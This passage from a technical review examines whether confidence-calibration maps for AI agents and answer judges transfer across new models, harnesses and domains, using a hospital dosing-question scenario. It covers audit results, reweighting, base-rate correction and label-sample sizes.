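A hospital that changes its supplier, or whose supplier updates the model, will want to know whether it can keep the old calibration map. *Pinocchio* (Hayes, Pal and colleagues, 2026) tested something similar with a small model, also called Pinocchio, that reads a question and another model's answer and estimates the probability that the answer is correct. It learned from the answers of seven models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6.

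On 13 unseen models, Pinocchio had an average AUROC of 0.814, compared with 0.862 on the original seven. The study also reports calibration for four of the new models, whose ECE was between 0.21 and 0.30. Fitting a new map for each model on 100 labelled answers reduced the ECE to 0.07–0.08 with Platt scaling and to 0.05–0.06 with isotonic regression. Much as with new tasks, Pinocchio could still rank answers from new models, but its probabilities needed recalibration.

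The choice of training models also affected ranking. When Pinocchio learned only from the four strongest models, its average AUROC on 11 unseen models was 0.649. Adding three weaker models to the training set raised it to 0.814, perhaps because strong models make too few mistakes to learn from.

#### A new model and a new harness

Replacing the harness can matter more than replacing the model. *EarlyEval* (2026) describes a program that monitors an agent's run and predicts whether it will succeed, so that evaluators can save money by stopping the run early. The program is trained on other agents' runs and has separate predictors for success and failure.

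The stopping threshold was set at 85% on TerminalBench. When the agent's model was new to the program, 82% of the runs stopped as successes did succeed, but only 69% did when the harness was new. Predictions of failure were correct 88% of the time with a new model and 92% with a new harness. The program relies on patterns in how an agent's actions and tool results follow one another, and the harness determines those patterns.

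A fitted calibration seems to hold better when the model changes less. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) found that a learned confidence estimator remained useful across stages of one model's training, but that larger changes in the model's internal activations could make the estimator less accurate.

#### Cao's audit of ten agents

*EarlyEval* mostly reports averages over agents, which could hide badly wrong predictions for an individual agent. Cao (2026) looked for such cases in *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, using a version of the same program and data from ten agents working on 500 software tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Cao trained the program on nine agents, applied it to the tenth and stopped each run once either predictor was at least 95% sure. The gap between confidence and accuracy is the average probability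 at those stops minus the share of predictions that came true.

Across all agents, the gap was 0.02 for predictions of success and 0.11 for predictions of failure. Correcting for each agent's success rate reduced the gap for predictions of failure to 0.04 and left the gap for predictions of success at 0.02.

Cao then left out two agents at a time, trained one program on the other eight and applied it to the two left out, so that any difference between their gaps could not come from different training. The median difference was 0.018 for predictions of success and 0.039 for predictions of failure. Cao had decided in advance that only a median of at least 0.05 would indicate a broad problem, and so found none.

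Two errors persisted, however, whichever agents the program had learned from, in both halves of the tasks, and at every threshold with enough data. Predictions that GPT-5 mini would succeed were too confident by 0.14, and predictions that Claude Opus 4.6 would fail were too confident by 0.11. Before the base-rate correction, the program's average confidence was 97% when it stopped a GPT-5 mini run as a success, but 78% of those runs succeeded.

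The median is a poor way to detect exceptions. Ten agents form 45 possible pairs. Any one agent appears in only 9 of them, and at least one of any two agents appears in 17, so two badly miscalibrated agents might barely change the median. The audit is good evidence against a general failure, but a hospital that uses one agent needs to know whether that agent is an exception.

Cao didn't replicate the two errors on TerminalBench. The program's confidence that GPT-5 mini would succeed never reached 95% there, so Cao couldn't measure that error. For failures of Claude Opus 4.6, the gap over 45 runs was 0.06, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.26, which is compatible with no error and with one twice as large as before. It is still unknown whether the errors come from the agents or from the combination of agent and benchmark.

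### Remedies and what they assume

A deployer can adjust a calibration map for a shift by giving some labelled cases more weight, correcting for a new base rate, or labelling new cases. Adjusting without new labels always requires an assumption. Afrin and Shihab show why with an example in which all answers look the same, but 25% are right in one deployment and 75% in another. A method without new labels must give the same confidence in both, so its confidence will be off by at least 0.25 in one of them.

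#### Reweighting

Reweighting corrects for a shift in the tasks. Each labelled case gets the weight

w = share of such questions in deployment / share of such questions in the benchmark

In the earlier example, look-ups make up 75% of the test and 25% of the nurses' questions, so each labelled look-up gets a weight of 1/3 and each calculation a weight of 3. The weighted accuracy at a stated confidence of 90% is then 60%, which matches the accuracy on the nurses' questions. To reweight the test, the hospital needs the nurses' questions but no new answers from pharmacists.

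Reweighting reduces precision because the result now depends mainly on a few heavily weighted cases. The effective number of labels is (Σw)² / Σw², where w is the weight of each label. For 300 labels, made up of 225 look-ups and 75 calculations, this is about 129.

Reweighting relies on the assumptions that the agent's chance of being right on each kind of question hasn't changed and that the benchmark contains every kind of question nurses ask. In Afrin and Shihab's artificial data, where both assumptions held, it lowered the Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256. It made no difference in the real transfers, because a simple classifier could tell the two domains' questions apart almost perfectly, so no benchmark questions were similar enough to be given extra weight. Reweighting is therefore more promising for a changed mix of familiar dosing questions than for a move from dosing to a new field.

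#### Correcting for the base rate

If only the base rate has changed, the correction adds the same amount to the log-odds of every answer:

logit(new confidence) = logit(old confidence) + ln(new odds of success / old odds of success)

When the share of correct answers falls from half to a fifth, the odds of a correct answer fall from 1 to 0.25, and the formula lowers a confidence of 0.8 to 0.5, as in the table at the start of this section. Cao applied the formula with each agent's true success rate, which removed more than half of the average gap for predictions of failure but little of the two persistent errors.

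A deployer usually doesn't know the new success rate, but can estimate it from how often the signal appears. If a share π of the answers is correct, the signal should appear in 0.8π + 0.2(1 − π) of all answers. If it appears in 32% of them, the estimate of π is 0.2.

This calculation assumes that right and wrong answers show the signal as often as before, and the result can be badly wrong if they don't. Suppose 20% of the answers are right, but 40% of the wrong ones now show the signal because the agent has become bolder. The signal then appears in 48% of all answers. The formula estimates a success rate of 47% and a corrected confidence of 0.78, but only a third of the answers with the signal are right.

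Something like this may have happened in the audit. A label-free correction of this kind helped on artificial data with a pure base-rate shift but made confidence worse in 49% of the real transfers.

#### Labelling a sample of deployment cases

Using labels from the ward requires fewer assumptions, namely that the sample is random, the labels are correct, and later questions resemble the sampled ones. The table compares the methods in the main part of the audit, where those that used labels from the new domain had only 16 labels.

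| Map | ECE | Change in Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.393 | – | – |
| Platt, from another domain | 0.371 | −0.052 | 34% |
| The same, reweighted | 0.371 | −0.052 | 34% |
| The same, corrected for base rate | 0.439 | +0.023 | 49% |
| Temperature, from another domain | 0.281 | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature, from all other domains | 0.271 | −0.163 | 17% |
| Platt, from 16 new labels | 0.257 | −0.136 | 12% |
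| Temperature, from 16 new labels | 0.254 | −0.171 | 9% |

Fitting a calibration on sixteen labels from the target domain worked better than transferring any map from another domain, but the result was still poor. The best method lowered the average Brier score from 0.414 for the raw confidence to 0.243, barely better than the 0.25 of a constant confidence of 0.5. Temperature scaling probably did well because it moved the scores of these very overconfident judges toward 0.5. A transferred Platt map can do more harm because it also carries over the old domain's base rate.

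Transferred maps did more harm than good for models that were better judges. Platt maps from another domain raised the average Brier score by 0.018 for four larger open models and by 0.052 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. With 16 new labels, Platt scaling lowered Claude's score by 0.052 and made none of its transfers worse. If an agent's raw confidence is already fairly good, the hospital may do better to leave it alone than to correct it with a map from another domain.

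A sample of 100 cases gives a usable check. If 90 of 100 answers are right, the standard error of the accuracy is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03

or 3 percentage points, so the true accuracy is probably between 84% and 96%. If the map's confidence averaged 0.97 on the same answers, the map is very likely too optimistic. The check is much weaker for a single confidence level. If 25 of the 100 answers have a corrected confidence of about 0.9, the standard error for that group is 6 points, and the interval reaches below the 80% that the hospital may require before acting. Halving a standard error takes four times as many labels.

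The hospital can then use the same labels to correct the map. Hayes and colleagues' results suggest that 100 labels are enough to fit a new Platt map. With fewer, the hospital could keep the old slope a and refit only the intercept b, which works like a base-rate correction.

A guaranteed limit on the error rate is harder to restore. Zollo and colleagues note that their method's formal guarantee no longer holds after a shift. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), a threshold set on one multiple-choice benchmark let the model answer 28.8% of the questions on another, compared with 69.5% for a threshold set on the second benchmark itself. For transfer between two sets of open-ended questions, no method produced a usable threshold. The paper attributes this to differences between the two sets, but labels from the target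 set alone didn't produce a usable threshold either, so the required error limit may have been too strict to meet.

The sample should come from all the answers the agent gives, including those that nobody questioned. If pharmacists check only the answers that worried a nurse, the agent will look worse than it is, and the sample will omit confident errors that nobody noticed.

When the supplier changes the model or the harness, the hospital can run the new version on the same 100 questions. If an answer gives the same dose as before, its old mark still applies unless the guideline has changed, so pharmacists need to mark only the answers that differ. The agent's stated confidence may have changed on all 100, so the hospital should compare it with the marks again before reusing the map. The hospital also needs some new questions each time, because nurses may ask the new agent about things they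 never asked the old one.
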